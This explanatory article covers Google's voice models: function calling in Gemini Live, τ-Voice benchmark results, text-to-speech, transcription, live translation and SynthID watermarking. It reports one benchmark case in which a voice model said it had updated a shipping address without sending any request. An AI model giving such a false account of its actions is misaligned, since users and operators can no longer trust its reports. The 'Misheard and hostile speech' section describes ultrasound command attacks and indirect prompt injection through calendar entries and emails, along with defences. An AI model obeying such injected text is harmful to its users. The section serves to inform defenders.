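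Byrne gives her booking reference, K7PB4D, and asks for a flight on Sunday morning. The model calls `find_booking` and then `search_flights`, and the airline's software returns two flights with their fees. The model reads them out. Byrne chooses the 9:40 and agrees to pay €45, and the model sends this request:

```json
{
  "id": "call-3",
  "name": "change_flight",
  "args": {
    "booking_reference": "K7PB4D",
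    "new_flight": "XY218",
    "fee_agreed_eur": 45
  }
}
```

The airline's software changes the booking and returns the result under the same ID:

```json
{
  "id": "call-3",
  "name": "change_flight",
  "response": {"status": "confirmed", "departs": "2026-12-13T09:40"}
}
```

Only now can the model truthfully tell Byrne that she has a seat on Sunday's flight.

The IDs matter when several requests run at once, because the results can arrive in any order. Gemini 4 Live can run several requests in parallel while it talks, according to TestingCatalog's *Google launches Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026). For example, it could look up baggage rules while searching for flights, but it would have to wait for the search results before rebooking, because the rebooking needs a flight number from them.

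### What speech adds

A voice model can mishear a code such as "K7PB4D" because P, B and D sound alike on the phone, whereas a chatbot receives the code exactly as the customer types it. If a model gets each character right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right in only 89% of calls. Names are even harder, because "Byrne" can sound just like "Burn" and only the caller knows the spelling. Google DeepMind says in *Live dialogue* that its models handle phone numbers, order IDs and email addresses "reliably and accurately".

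Callers also correct themselves mid-sentence. Byrne might say, "Put me on Saturday, no, sorry, Sunday." Scale AI's Audio MultiChallenge, a test of spoken conversation, includes such corrections. On the whole test, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google's model from March, scored 36.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 34.7%, according to *Benchmark Trade-offs Define Voice Agent Performance*.

If Byrne changes her mind after the model has sent the request, her interruption cancels it on Google's side. But the airline's software may have already moved the booking, and the cancellation message doesn't undo that. The developer has to write separate code to reverse the change.

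When a booking system is slow, a caller who hears nothing for five seconds may think the line has dropped. The Live models can keep talking during the wait, but they must not claim an action is complete while the request is still pending. At that point they can truthfully say "I'm moving your flight now" but not "I've moved your flight."

Some requests also need the caller's agreement first. A mistaken rebooking, unlike a mistaken search, can cost money and give up a seat that someone else then takes. The model should therefore read back the date, flight and fee and wait for a clear yes, not just an "mm-hmm", before calling `change_flight`.

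### ComplexFuncBench Audio

ComplexFuncBench Audio tests whether a model can turn spoken requests into the right sequence of function calls. It is the audio version of *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025), a text benchmark of 1,000 requests about travel, such as hotels, flights and car rental. Each request takes about five calls on average. The model often has to work out a value the user didn't give, such as the check-out date for a three-night stay, or take it from the result of an earlier call.

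The version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio that Xu and Sainath announced in December 2025 scored 71.5% on this test. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 90.8%.

Yet 3.1 Flash Live, even at its highest thinking level, completed only 37.7% of the tasks in τ-Voice ("tau-voice"), which simulates whole customer service calls and evidently requires more than choosing the right functions.

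### τ-Voice: a whole phone call

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models on 278 customer service tasks: 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. The model has a set of functions and a policy document, and it must work out what the caller wants and whether the policy allows it. The tasks, functions and scoring are the same as in Sierra's earlier text benchmark, so the voice and text results are directly comparable (Sierra, *tau voice benchmarking real time voice agents on real world tasks*).

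The callers are software too. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes what they say, including the "um"s, and a speech synthesiser from ElevenLabs reads it in one of seven voices. Callers in the "clean" condition have American accents and never interrupt. The "realistic" condition adds other accents, street noise, barking dogs and short gaps in the sound. Its callers also cough, interrupt, murmur "mm-hmm" and say things like "hold on" to someone else in the room. Both conditions use telephone-quality sound.

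After the call, a program compares the company's database with the correct final state. If Byrne's booking ended up on Saturday, the model would fail, even if the conversation had gone well. The test also checks that the model gave the caller the required information. The score, called pass@1, is the share of tasks a model completes on a single attempt.

OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The three voice models that Ray and colleagues tested managed far fewer:

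| Voice model | Clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| xAI Grok Voice Agent | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio | 31% | 26% |

Google's model scored lowest in both conditions, but its score fell the least when conditions got worse. In the retail tasks, unfamiliar accents lowered its score by one point and Grok's by 18. Interruptions, coughs and asides lowered the Google model's score by 11 points. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the accent results are only a rough guide to how the models would handle real speakers.

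The researchers then examined 91 failed calls on tasks that models had usually completed in text or with clean audio. They blamed the voice model for 77 failures and the simulated caller for 14. Of the 77, 29 came from faulty reasoning, 26 from misheard words and 12 from hallucination, where the model makes something up. In the other ten, the model stopped responding or ran out of time.

Identity checks caused the most trouble. The models got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them letter by letter, and a caller who fails the check can't do anything else. In one hallucination, the model told the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without sending any request.

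In the conference talk *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, Ray traced 94.8% of failures to weak general conversational skills rather than missing knowledge of a particular industry. If that is right, a model that got better at taking down a spelled name would work better for airlines, shops and phone companies.

The simulated callers are in some ways easier to deal with than real ones, because they are more patient and never forget anything. The functions also return results instantly, so the test leaves out the awkward silence while a booking system works. The range of voices is narrow too. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a later benchmark for voice agents, says of its own callers that "synthetic personas are not a speaker population".

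### Gemini 4 Live's 79.6%

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In the spring, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the best score on Artificial Analysis' version of the test, 52.1%, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. The site has since adopted τ-Voice 2.0, whose scores are not comparable with those from the earlier version. The new version has 50 tasks in each of the three areas and uses the newer GPT-5.5 to play the caller. Artificial Analysis averages three attempts at each task, and discards and repeats calls in which the simulated caller contradicts its instructions.

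On version 2.0, Google reports 79.6% for Gemini 4 Live at its high thinking level and 65.1% for Gemini 3.8 Live. McNeal described the gain as "about a 14% improvement". The difference is 14.5 percentage points:

79.6 − 65.1 = 14.5 points

14.5 ÷ 65.1 = 22%

The reported 14% is therefore a gain in percentage points, and the relative improvement is 22%.

The 65.1% probably belongs to 3.8 Live Extended Thinking rather than the default 3.8 Live. Artificial Analysis' overall index gives equal weight to reasoning, τ-Voice, preference and success with human callers, so you can calculate any one score from the index and the other three. The site has to convert preference from Elo points into a percentage first, and its figures fit the expected share of wins against a model rated 800.

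With that rule, the December index implies τ-Voice 2.0 scores of 79.5% for Gemini 4 Live and 65.2% for Extended Thinking, which nearly match Google's figures. It implies 36% for the default 3.8 Live. A company that switches from the default model to Gemini 4 Live at its high setting could therefore see scores rise by about 44 points on tasks like these.

The rivals' version 2.0 scores in the table are estimates from the same calculation. The version 1.0 column gives the scores still listed on the site in early December. For the older models, these had not changed since November.

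| Model | τ-Voice 1.0 | τ-Voice 2.0 | Success with human callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (high) | 82.8% | about 87% | 93.0% |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 74.5% | about 81% | 88.3% |
| **Gemini 4 Live (high)** | 75.0% | 79.6%, reported by Google | 90.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 59.3% | about 75% | 90.2% |
| SpaceXAI Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | about 67% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (high) | 68.6% | about 65% | 86.0% |
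| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | about 36% | 94.6% |

Gemini 4 Live scores about the same as the stronger version of GPT-Live-1 and lower than Phonic 1.1. With 150 tasks and three attempts at each, the margin of error on a score near 80% is roughly 4 to 6 points, so the one-point gap between Gemini 4 Live and GPT-Live-1 is too small to show which is better. The test conditions also differ slightly, because OpenAI's models get extra instructions to pass reasoning and function calls to a separate model. Artificial Analysis noted in November that the OpenAI models' version 1.0 scores came from a single attempt per task.

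The last column covers the 15 errands in the site's Arena that require function calls, such as booking a dental check-up. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, a conversation succeeds if the model makes every required final request with the correct details and takes no unintended final action. The default 3.8 Live succeeds in 94.6% of these conversations, though it fails most τ-Voice tasks. Booking a check-up takes one or two decisions, while a τ-Voice caller may want to return one item, exchange another and correct an address in the same conversation. The cheaper model may therefore be the better choice for a dental practice.

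Gemini 3.8 Live may also be more pleasant to talk to than Gemini 4 Live. In early December, it had a preference Elo score of 1,063 to the newer model's 949, which implies that people would prefer it in about 66% of votes. Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* ran 20 systems through 50 airline scenarios, including rebookings, and found a similar conflict, reporting a consistent trade-off between accuracy and the caller's experience.

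### Succeeding every time

Errors add up over a call, as they do over a series of video edits. Moving Byrne's flight takes about five steps: finding the booking, checking her identity, searching for flights, agreeing on the fee and making the change. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, and one mistake does not make another more likely, all five succeed in about 77% of calls. For 95% of calls to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

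If reading details back to the caller exposed half of the errors at each step, and the model then fixed them, the success rate would rise to 97.5% for each step and 88% for the whole call.

A company also needs to know whether a model that succeeds once will succeed again. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of this, pass^k, in *τ-bench* (2024), the text benchmark from which τ-Voice descends. It is the chance that a model completes the same task in all k of k separate attempts, averaged over the tasks. If a model succeeded in c out of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

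pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With two successes in three attempts, for example, pass^1 is 67%, pass^2 is 33% and pass^3 is zero.

Gemini 4 Live's 79.6% is an average over single attempts, so it doesn't measure how consistently the model completes the same task. If the model had a 79.6% chance of success on every task, its pass^3, the share of tasks it completes three times in a row, would be about 50%. If it always completed the same four-fifths of the tasks and always failed the rest, its pass^3 would be about 80%. In the second case, a company could send the difficult requests to human staff, but in the first it could not predict which calls would go wrong.

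Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule in τ-Entity, which tests whether a model can take down one exact value over the phone, such as a person's name, a code or a drug name. Each of the 200 tasks runs once with ordinary sound, once with heavy line noise and once with heavy distortion of the caller's speech. The model gets credit only if the value is right all three times. The test would be a good check of Google DeepMind's claim about phone numbers and order IDs, but the site's December leaderboard had no results for it.

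### Misheard and hostile speech

A voice agent can act on speech that wasn't meant for it. Ray and colleagues measured how often models correctly ignored coughs, "mm-hmm"s and remarks to other people. Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio scored 54% and GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 6%. In one call, the caller told someone else to give them a moment, and Google's model stopped talking and answered, "Sure, take your time." That was harmless, but if the model was waiting for Byrne to approve the €45 fee and someone near her said "yes, do it", the same mistake would cost her money.

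*DolphinAttack* (Zhang et al., 2017) showed that attackers could use ultrasound, which people can't hear, to send commands to the voice assistants of the time. Software can also now copy a person's voice from a recording, so a familiar voice doesn't prove who is speaking.

Hostile instructions can also arrive as text in the results of function calls, an attack called indirect prompt injection. For example, a user asks about today's appointments, the software returns a calendar entry that a stranger wrote, and the model follows an instruction hidden in it. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated such attacks on Gemini assistants, including one that operated devices in a home. Google responded by adding defences, including asking users to confirm sensitive actions.

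The risk grows as the assistants gain access to more accounts. Joshi (2026) announced hands-free inbox management in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, and anyone can send an email to a user's inbox. Someone listening while driving is also less likely to spot a suspicious message than someone reading.

In its general guide to function calling, Google advises developers to get the user's approval before any call with significant consequences, such as placing an order. It also recommends precise descriptions of each function, fixed lists of permitted values where possible, a small set of relevant functions, and proper authentication and authorisation for outside systems. For apps that connect directly to the Live API, it recommends short-lived access tokens instead of permanent keys.

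The strongest of these protections are in the company's own software, because they work even when the model is wrong. Byrne's airline could refuse to change any booking until the caller passed an identity check, and reject any fee that did not match its quote. It could also hold the new seat for ten minutes and text her the change to approve, so she would see a misheard "Saturday" before losing her original flight.

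## Speech synthesis, transcription and live translation

A voice agent composes its own replies. Google's text-to-speech (TTS), Transcribe and Live Translate models work from words that someone else supplies.

### Reading a script aloud

Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and the cheaper 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS turn text into recorded speech. The developer supplies the text, chooses a voice and can add a short description of the delivery. In its developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, Google recommends these models for audiobooks, podcasts and other work where the wording must be exact.

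The 3.8 models treat the script as words to speak and nothing else. With earlier models, developers could write stage directions into the text. If they do that now, the listener may hear the narrator say "in a whisper". Directions for a whole passage go into a separate style field, while momentary sounds and pauses go into the script as audio tags, a feature that Google announced in April with *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*. Here is a passage from an invented ghost story in the format of Google's API:

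```json
{
  "type": "text",
  "text": "The lighthouse had been dark for years. <short pause> So who was on the stairs? <gasp> It was only the CAT.",
  "annotations": [{
    "type": "speech_metadata",
    "style": "whispered, slow and tense"
  }]
}
```

The style field sets the tone and pace of all three sentences, and can also set pitch and volume. The tags in angle brackets add a pause after the first sentence and a gasp after the second. Capital letters put the stress on "cat". To make the narrator sound relieved in the last sentence, the developer has to split the passage before it and give the second part its own style.

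Google recommends about 35 tags, all for pauses or vocal sounds such as yawns and shrieks. It advises against tags for sound effects such as applause.

### Voices, speakers and languages

Developers can pick one of 30 featured voices, each with a one-word label such as "firm" or "gravelly", or search a much larger library. They can also describe a new voice in words, or copy a real person's voice with that person's recorded consent.

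One request can include two speakers, and the developer labels each turn with the speaker's name. The developer can also put a listener's reactions inside the other speaker's turn, between vertical bars. In "We open on Friday |oh really?| if the paint dries", the second voice says "oh really?" while the first is talking. Google says 3.8 Flash handles overlapping speech better than Flash-Lite.

To produce a play with three characters or a dialogue between two custom voices, the developer has to generate each turn separately and join the recordings.

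When speech is generated in separate requests, a character's voice may change from one to the next. A developer who used the older 3.1 model reported this problem on Google's forum, in *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS Preview*. With the same voice and settings, one recording could sound right and the next like a different, older or younger person. The developer reached the model through another company's software, so Google's model may not have been the only cause.

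Google blames most of this drift on long character descriptions that developers carry over from earlier models. It trained the 3.8 models to follow a sample of the chosen voice first, and extra text makes them deviate from that sample. Even an instruction to keep the voice the same makes drift worse. Google advises developers to set a character's age, accent and personality when they create the voice, then leave the style field empty or nearly empty.

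The models detect the language of the script automatically. Flash supports more than 130 languages and Flash-Lite more than 100, up from just over 70 for the 3.1 model. Swedish, Finnish, Thai and Swahili are among the languages that only Flash supports.

In the summer, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* listed 3.1 Flash TTS at $18.30 per million characters. At that rate, a novel of 500,000 characters would cost about $9 to narrate. It would cost $5 with Simba 3.2, the cheapest of the leading models, and $42.50 with StepAudio 2.5. Google recommends Flash-Lite as the economical replacement for 3.1 Flash TTS, and Flash only for difficult acting, unusual dialects and long narration.

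### How listeners rate the voices

Google DeepMind's *Speech generation*, the product page for these models, includes results from Voice Arena, where people choose between recordings by unnamed models. The Elo scores in this table can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Language | 3.8 Flash | 3.8 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash | Best rival in Google's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,061 | 1,087 | 1,051 | Cartesia Sonic 3.6: 1,068 |
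| Japanese | 1,232 | 1,152 | 1,148 | ElevenLabs v3: 1,048 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 1,104 | 1,134 | 1,094 | Cartesia Sonic 3.6: 1,080 |
| Vietnamese | 1,135 | 1,156 | 1,099 | ElevenLabs v3: 1,043 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 1,204 | 1,181 | 1,135 | ElevenLabs v3: 1,020 |
| Hindi | 1,106 | 1,076 | 1,086 | Cartesia Sonic 3.6: 1,104 |
| Mexican Spanish | 1,152 | 1,146 | 1,092 | Cartesia Sonic 3.6: 1,089 |

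Google's lead is widest in Japanese and Arabic, though Cartesia has no score in either language. A gap of 184 points means that listeners should prefer 3.8 Flash to ElevenLabs v3 in about 74% of votes. In English, the scores are close. Flash-Lite should beat Cartesia's model in only 53% of votes, and the more expensive Flash scores slightly below it.

The cheaper Flash-Lite also beats Flash in English, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, so the more expensive model doesn't always have the more popular voice. In Hindi, Flash-Lite scores lower than the 3.1 model it replaces. Google gives no vote counts or margins of error, so gaps of 10 or 20 points could be chance. On Artificial Analysis' board, a score based on nearly 3,000 votes still had a margin of error of ±13.

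To measure expressiveness, Google relies on tests from Hume AI, a company that specialises in emotion in speech. On Hume's overall index of reliability and expressiveness, Flash scores 0.920, Flash-Lite 0.914 and the highest-scoring rival, Cartesia, 0.840. The 3.1 model scored 0.783. But ElevenLabs v3 comes closer than Flash to the way a human speaker varies from turn to turn, scoring 5.00 to Flash's 4.58. Flash scores 4.34 for following a single style tag, barely above the 3.1 model's 4.31.

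Hume has ties to Google, so it is not a disinterested judge. Its chief executive, Alan Cowen, moved to Google DeepMind in January along with several engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). Google also received a non-exclusive licence to some of Hume's technology, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals* reported. In September, Rechis and Cowen (2026) announced the 3.8 models for Google in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*. These ties don't make the scores wrong, but people who had built Hume's technology were by then working on Google's voices and may share Hume's idea of what good speech sounds like.

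Most of the independent evidence is about the previous model, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. Artificial Analysis plays listeners two recordings of the same text and asks which sounds more natural. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS ranked second in June with 1,222 points, two behind the leader, and third later in the summer with 1,212, behind Simba 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus.

A newer Alibaba model, Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus, has since taken first place for quality in Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models*. Google's first places are only among the rivals it chose for its tables, which leave out Alibaba and include ElevenLabs' v3 but not the v4 that Artificial Analysis now tests.

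### Turning speech into text

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe converts speech to text. One version handles recordings, and another, Transcribe Live, returns text as someone speaks. Both detect more than 85 languages. The language can change during a recording because the model identifies it separately for each utterance, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*.

For recordings, the model can mark when each word was spoken and by whom. It separates speakers by grouping stretches of speech by voice, a process called diarization. The transcript uses labels such as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", and someone has to add the names. Google supports this for up to three speakers and calls anything beyond that experimental, so it suits interviews better than board meetings.

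Context helps the model transcribe words that sound alike or were rare in its training data. A developer can supply a list of names and technical terms, and the model then favours those spellings. Nora Byrne's airline could supply its passengers' surnames, which would make "Byrne" more likely than "Burn". In Antigravity, Google's programming tool, the model can also use the screen and chat history to get file names right, if the user permits it.

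A "smart" transcription mode removes each "um", adds formatting and applies the speaker's own corrections. gmagazine repeats an example from Google's documentation in which someone proposes to "invite Alice and, wait no, Bob and Carol". The smart transcript names only Bob and Carol.

That is probably what the speaker meant, but a reader of the smart transcript wouldn't know that Alice was mentioned, which a lawyer or journalist may need to know. Smart mode also can't be combined with speaker labels or word timings, so a company that wants a readable version and a full record has to transcribe the recording twice.

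Google uses the same model for dictation in several of its own products. On Android phones it runs Rambler, a feature of the Gboard keyboard that turns rambling speech into tidy text. In the Gemini app for Mac, it can also pass a spoken request to another Gemini model, for instance to summarise a file or make an image.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with a correct version and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (S), where one word replaces another; deletions (D), where a word is missing; and insertions (I), where the transcript has an extra word. It then divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

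WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Suppose a doctor says, "Take two white tablets after breakfast but not on Sunday", which is ten words. The transcript reads, "Take two white tablets after the breakfast but on Monday." The word "the" is an insertion, the missing "not" is a deletion, and "Monday" is a substitution for "Sunday":

(1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 10 = 30%

The extra "the" and the missing "not" each add ten percentage points to the error rate, although the first is harmless and the second reverses the instruction. A low error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a transcript is safe to act on. The rate can exceed 100% if a model inserts enough words that nobody said.

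The measure also depends on what counts as correct. Smart mode is meant to remove filler words like "um", but it would lose points for each one it removed if it were scored against a word-for-word reference.

### How accurate Transcribe is

At the launch, Google reported two sets of results in *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*. It credited the first to Artificial Analysis. The second came from FLEURS, a public collection of spoken sentences, and Google did not name an outside tester for it.

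| Test | Live speech | Recordings | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' average | 4.0% | 2.6% | Artificial Analysis, as reported by Google |
| FLEURS, selected major languages | 5.50% | 5.04% | Google |

A ten-minute call at 150 words a minute has 1,500 words. An error rate of 4.0% means about 60 mistakes in the live transcript, and 2.6% means 39 in a transcript of the recording. If mistakes fell at random, 44% of 20-word sentences would have no errors in the live transcript, compared with 59% in a transcript of the recording. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in difficult passages, so more of the other sentences are free of errors.

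Live transcription is harder than transcribing a recording because the model may have to output a word before it receives the rest of the sentence. In "I need a new sole for this shoe", for example, the word "shoe" shows that the speaker means "sole" and not "soul". The resulting loss of accuracy is much smaller on FLEURS than in Artificial Analysis' tests, perhaps because FLEURS consists of sentences read aloud, which are easier to follow than spontaneous speech.

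Neither set of figures is much help to someone who needs a particular language. Google averaged its FLEURS results over "a set of top languages and locales", not all 85, and an average error rate of 5% could include 3% for one language and 10% for another. Less widely spoken languages may do worse, since there is usually less recorded speech to train on. Google also says the model performs strongly in noisy places, but does not give separate error rates for quiet and noisy recordings.

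Transcribe delivers the final text in 70% less time than Chirp 3, the model it replaced, a figure that Google also attributes to Artificial Analysis. The time saved matters most in a cascade, which can't reply until it has the transcript.

Google DeepMind's August model card, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), lists hallucinations, occasional slowness and timeouts as known problems. Hallucinations are especially troublesome in a transcript because readers can mistake invented words for the speaker's. The card also gives a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, so newer names and products probably belong in the custom word list.

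### Translating before the sentence ends

Live Translate converts continuous speech into speech in another language, with a written version alongside. Google's models produce the translation while the speaker is still talking, as simultaneous interpreters do, whereas older systems wait for the speaker to finish a turn.

This forces a choice that Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* describes as a trade-off between waiting for context and staying in sync. Japanese shows the problem well because the verb comes at the end. The sentence *Kinō eki de kasa o nakushimashita* means "Yesterday I lost my umbrella at the station", but its parts arrive in this order:

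| New words | Meaning | What an English interpreter can safely say |
|---|---|---|
| *Kinō* | yesterday | "Yesterday" |
| *eki de* | at the station | "at the station" |
| *kasa o* | an umbrella, as the object of the verb | Nothing yet |
| *nakushimashita* | lost | "I lost my umbrella" |

After the third row, a listener still can't tell whether the speaker bought, found or lost an umbrella. Japanese also marks "not" on the verb, so the listener learns only at the end whether the sentence is negative. An interpreter who starts sooner has to stall or guess. Live captions can replace a wrong "bought" with "lost", but an interpreter has to correct the mistake aloud while the speaker carries on.

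Word order also causes a problem when interpreting from English into Japanese. "Lost" is the third word of the English sentence, and the interpreter has to remember it until they have said everything else.

### A faster start and a longer lag

The main selling point of Gemini 4 Live Translate is that it starts sooner. As McNeal reported at the launch, the wait fell from over three seconds to under two. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) gives the exact figures from Google DeepMind's evaluation, along with a second measure that got worse:

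| Google's test | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of speech to first translated sound | 3.20 s | 1.83 s |
| Average lag on individual words | 4.00 s | 4.81 s |
| Translation quality, out of 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The first row is the silence at the beginning, which has shrunk by 43%. For the second row, Google matches each word with its translation and measures the time from the end of the first to the start of the second. That lag has grown by 20%.

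The new model starts translating sooner than the old one, but its delay then grows more. If the speaker's first word lasts 0.4 seconds and the first translated sound corresponds to it, the new model starts about 1.4 seconds behind the speaker and the old one about 2.8 seconds behind. Averaged over all words, the delay is 4.8 seconds for the new model and 4.0 seconds for the old one.

This may be a sensible strategy. A model can say "Yesterday, at the station" almost at once and then wait for the verb, which would shorten the opening silence without making it guess the verb. Better word order could also add to the lag, because moving an English verb to the end of a Hindi or Japanese sentence delays that word by several seconds. Both explanations fit the higher quality score and Google's report of better results between languages with very different word order, such as English and Hindi. Google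 hasn't published the word-by-word timings that would confirm either.

Hearing the translation start early reassures a tourist that the phone is working. In a conversation across a table, how soon the translation finishes matters more, because a listener who answers as soon as the other person stops talking may miss nearly five seconds of it.

### How Google measured quality

Google's test used 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs, including English to Japanese and German to English. A program scored the translations by finding their errors. The *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) identifies the method used for the previous model as AutoMQM, which sorts translation errors into categories and turns them into a score. A score of 0.64 is a clear improvement over 0.54, but the scores are useful mainly for comparing models on the same material and do not show the percentage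 of words translated correctly.

The results cover twelve language pairs, a small sample of what Google offers, which it advertises as more than 70 languages and 2,000 language pairs. Seventy languages form 2,415 possible pairs, so Google seems to count both directions as one pair and to cover most of them. The results are weak evidence of translation quality for a pair such as Finnish and Swahili.

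Google produced all of these figures by testing its own models through its own API. GeekRadar reported the results but didn't repeat the measurements, and it notes that timings may differ on a phone or in a noisy room.

### Keeping the speaker's voice

Live Translate is designed to preserve the speaker's intonation, pace and pitch, which helps listeners in a group keep track of who is talking. According to McNeal, Google claims that the new model leads in speaker similarity (how closely the translated voice resembles the original) and keeps the voice more consistent.

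In June, Google DeepMind warned that the 3.5 model's voice could shift after a long pause, change gender, or stay the same when several people spoke in quick succession. The August card repeats the warning but omits the gender change, which Google may have fixed by then. The model could also misidentify the language when speakers had non-native accents, used similar languages or switched rapidly between them.

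Background noise and the model's own output caused trouble too. When a phone plays a translation through its loudspeaker, the microphone picks it up, and the app may start translating its own speech. Gemini 4 Live Translate has automatic echo reduction to prevent this, and ordinary headphones avoid the problem altogether.

On Google's forum, one developer reported a more damaging fault in the 3.5 model, under the title *gemini-3.5-live-translate-preview consistently truncates the last words of translated audio output*. The written translation was often complete, but the audio stopped before the end. In a translation into Japanese, the missing word would usually be the verb, because it normally comes last in the sentence.

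## How generated video and speech are labelled

Google uses two kinds of label to help people identify media made with its AI. SynthID is a watermark, a signal in the picture or sound that people can't see or hear. Content Credentials are a signed record of a file's origin and edits, stored with the file. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reported that by May 2026 Google had put SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio.

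### How SynthID hides and finds a signal

Google DeepMind's *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version of SynthID, which uses two neural networks. An encoder changes a finished picture very slightly, and a decoder detects whether a picture contains such a change.

Google trains the two networks together. The encoder f takes a picture x and produces a marked copy, f(x). A program then alters both the marked copy and the original in ways that ordinary users might, such as compressing or recolouring them. The decoder g should answer +1 for the marked copy and −1 for the original. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

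ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), while d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here τ is the random alteration, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and d measures how different the marked copy looks from the original. A signal that disappears when the picture is compressed does not reduce the penalty, so training makes the encoder more likely to produce signals that last.

The limit ε keeps the mark invisible. Raising the limit would make the mark easier to detect but also easier to see. To test candidate versions, the researchers looked at marked and unmarked copies side by side and tried to pick the marked one. They usually aimed for a success rate of 40 to 60%, about the same as guessing. Pictures with little detail can be harder to mark invisibly.

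After training, Google sets the confidence threshold at which the decoder reports a mark. With a lower threshold, the decoder finds more marked pictures but also wrongly flags more unmarked ones. The mark can also carry a short message, called a payload, which helps Google distinguish between models or users. Longer messages are harder to recover from a damaged picture.

SynthID watermarks a video's frames and soundtrack separately, embedding the audio watermark in the sound wave itself, according to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site. Gemini can therefore report a watermark in the sound between 10 and 20 seconds but none in the picture, as might happen if someone had dubbed real footage with a synthetic voice.

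Gowal and colleagues designed SynthID to work on the output of any model, so Google doesn't need a separate watermark for each way of generating images. For video and audio, the encoder can do most of its processing while the model is still generating, which matters for live speech.

### How Content Credentials differ

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a program saves a clip, it writes a record of the tools and edits used to make the clip. It also calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and signs the whole record with a secret key.

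Anyone with suitable software can then check the signature and recalculate the hash. If someone has changed the clip without updating the record, the two hashes differ and the check fails. If the check succeeds, the Gemini app shows who signed the record, for example "Info by Google LLC". A valid signature doesn't prove that the record is true.

A record of this kind can hold much more information than a watermark, and it also works for media made without AI. Google's Pixel 10 phone, for example, adds Content Credentials to its photographs. But Gowal and colleagues note that metadata is often lost by accident, and a screenshot doesn't copy it, though a screenshot of an Omni clip would usually keep the watermark.

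A check can also fail for innocent reasons, and Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists several. For instance, the Gemini app accepts only version 2.2 or later of the standard, and it can't use records that an app stores online instead of in the file.

### Which outputs carry which label

| Output | SynthID | Content Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Omni video from the Gemini app, Flow or YouTube | Yes | Yes |
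| Omni video from the API | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Speech from the Live, Live Translate and TTS models | Yes | Not confirmed |

At the launch in May, Google said that all Omni videos would carry SynthID. On its Omni page, Google DeepMind mentions Content Credentials only for the three consumer products in the first row, so it is unclear whether the API, Google Vids and Google Ads also use them. A developer can find out by checking a downloaded clip.

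Google DeepMind promises a SynthID watermark on "all audio outputs" from the Audio family. This doesn't cover Transcribe, which produces text. The watermark is little help to someone listening on a live call, who would have to record the call and check the recording afterwards.

### Where people can check

| Tool | What it recognises | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Google's SynthID marks; Content Credentials on the web and Android | Videos under 90 seconds, audio under an hour; about ten checks of each type of media in 24 hours |
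| Chrome and Google Search | Google's SynthID marks | Users go through Gemini in Chrome or Search features such as Lens |
| SynthID Detector website | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Daily limits; no bulk checks by software |
| Content Detection API on Google Cloud | Images from Google's and other popular models | For businesses; no video or audio |

The SynthID Detector had been open only to selected testers since 2025. Google opened it to everyone in early October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). For video and audio, the website shows which segments contain a mark. Google says the detector will soon recognise Apple's marks too.

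Unlike the others, the Cloud service looks for visual traces of AI generation, such as unusual noise patterns, according to InfoQ (2026). It can therefore flag images that have no watermark.

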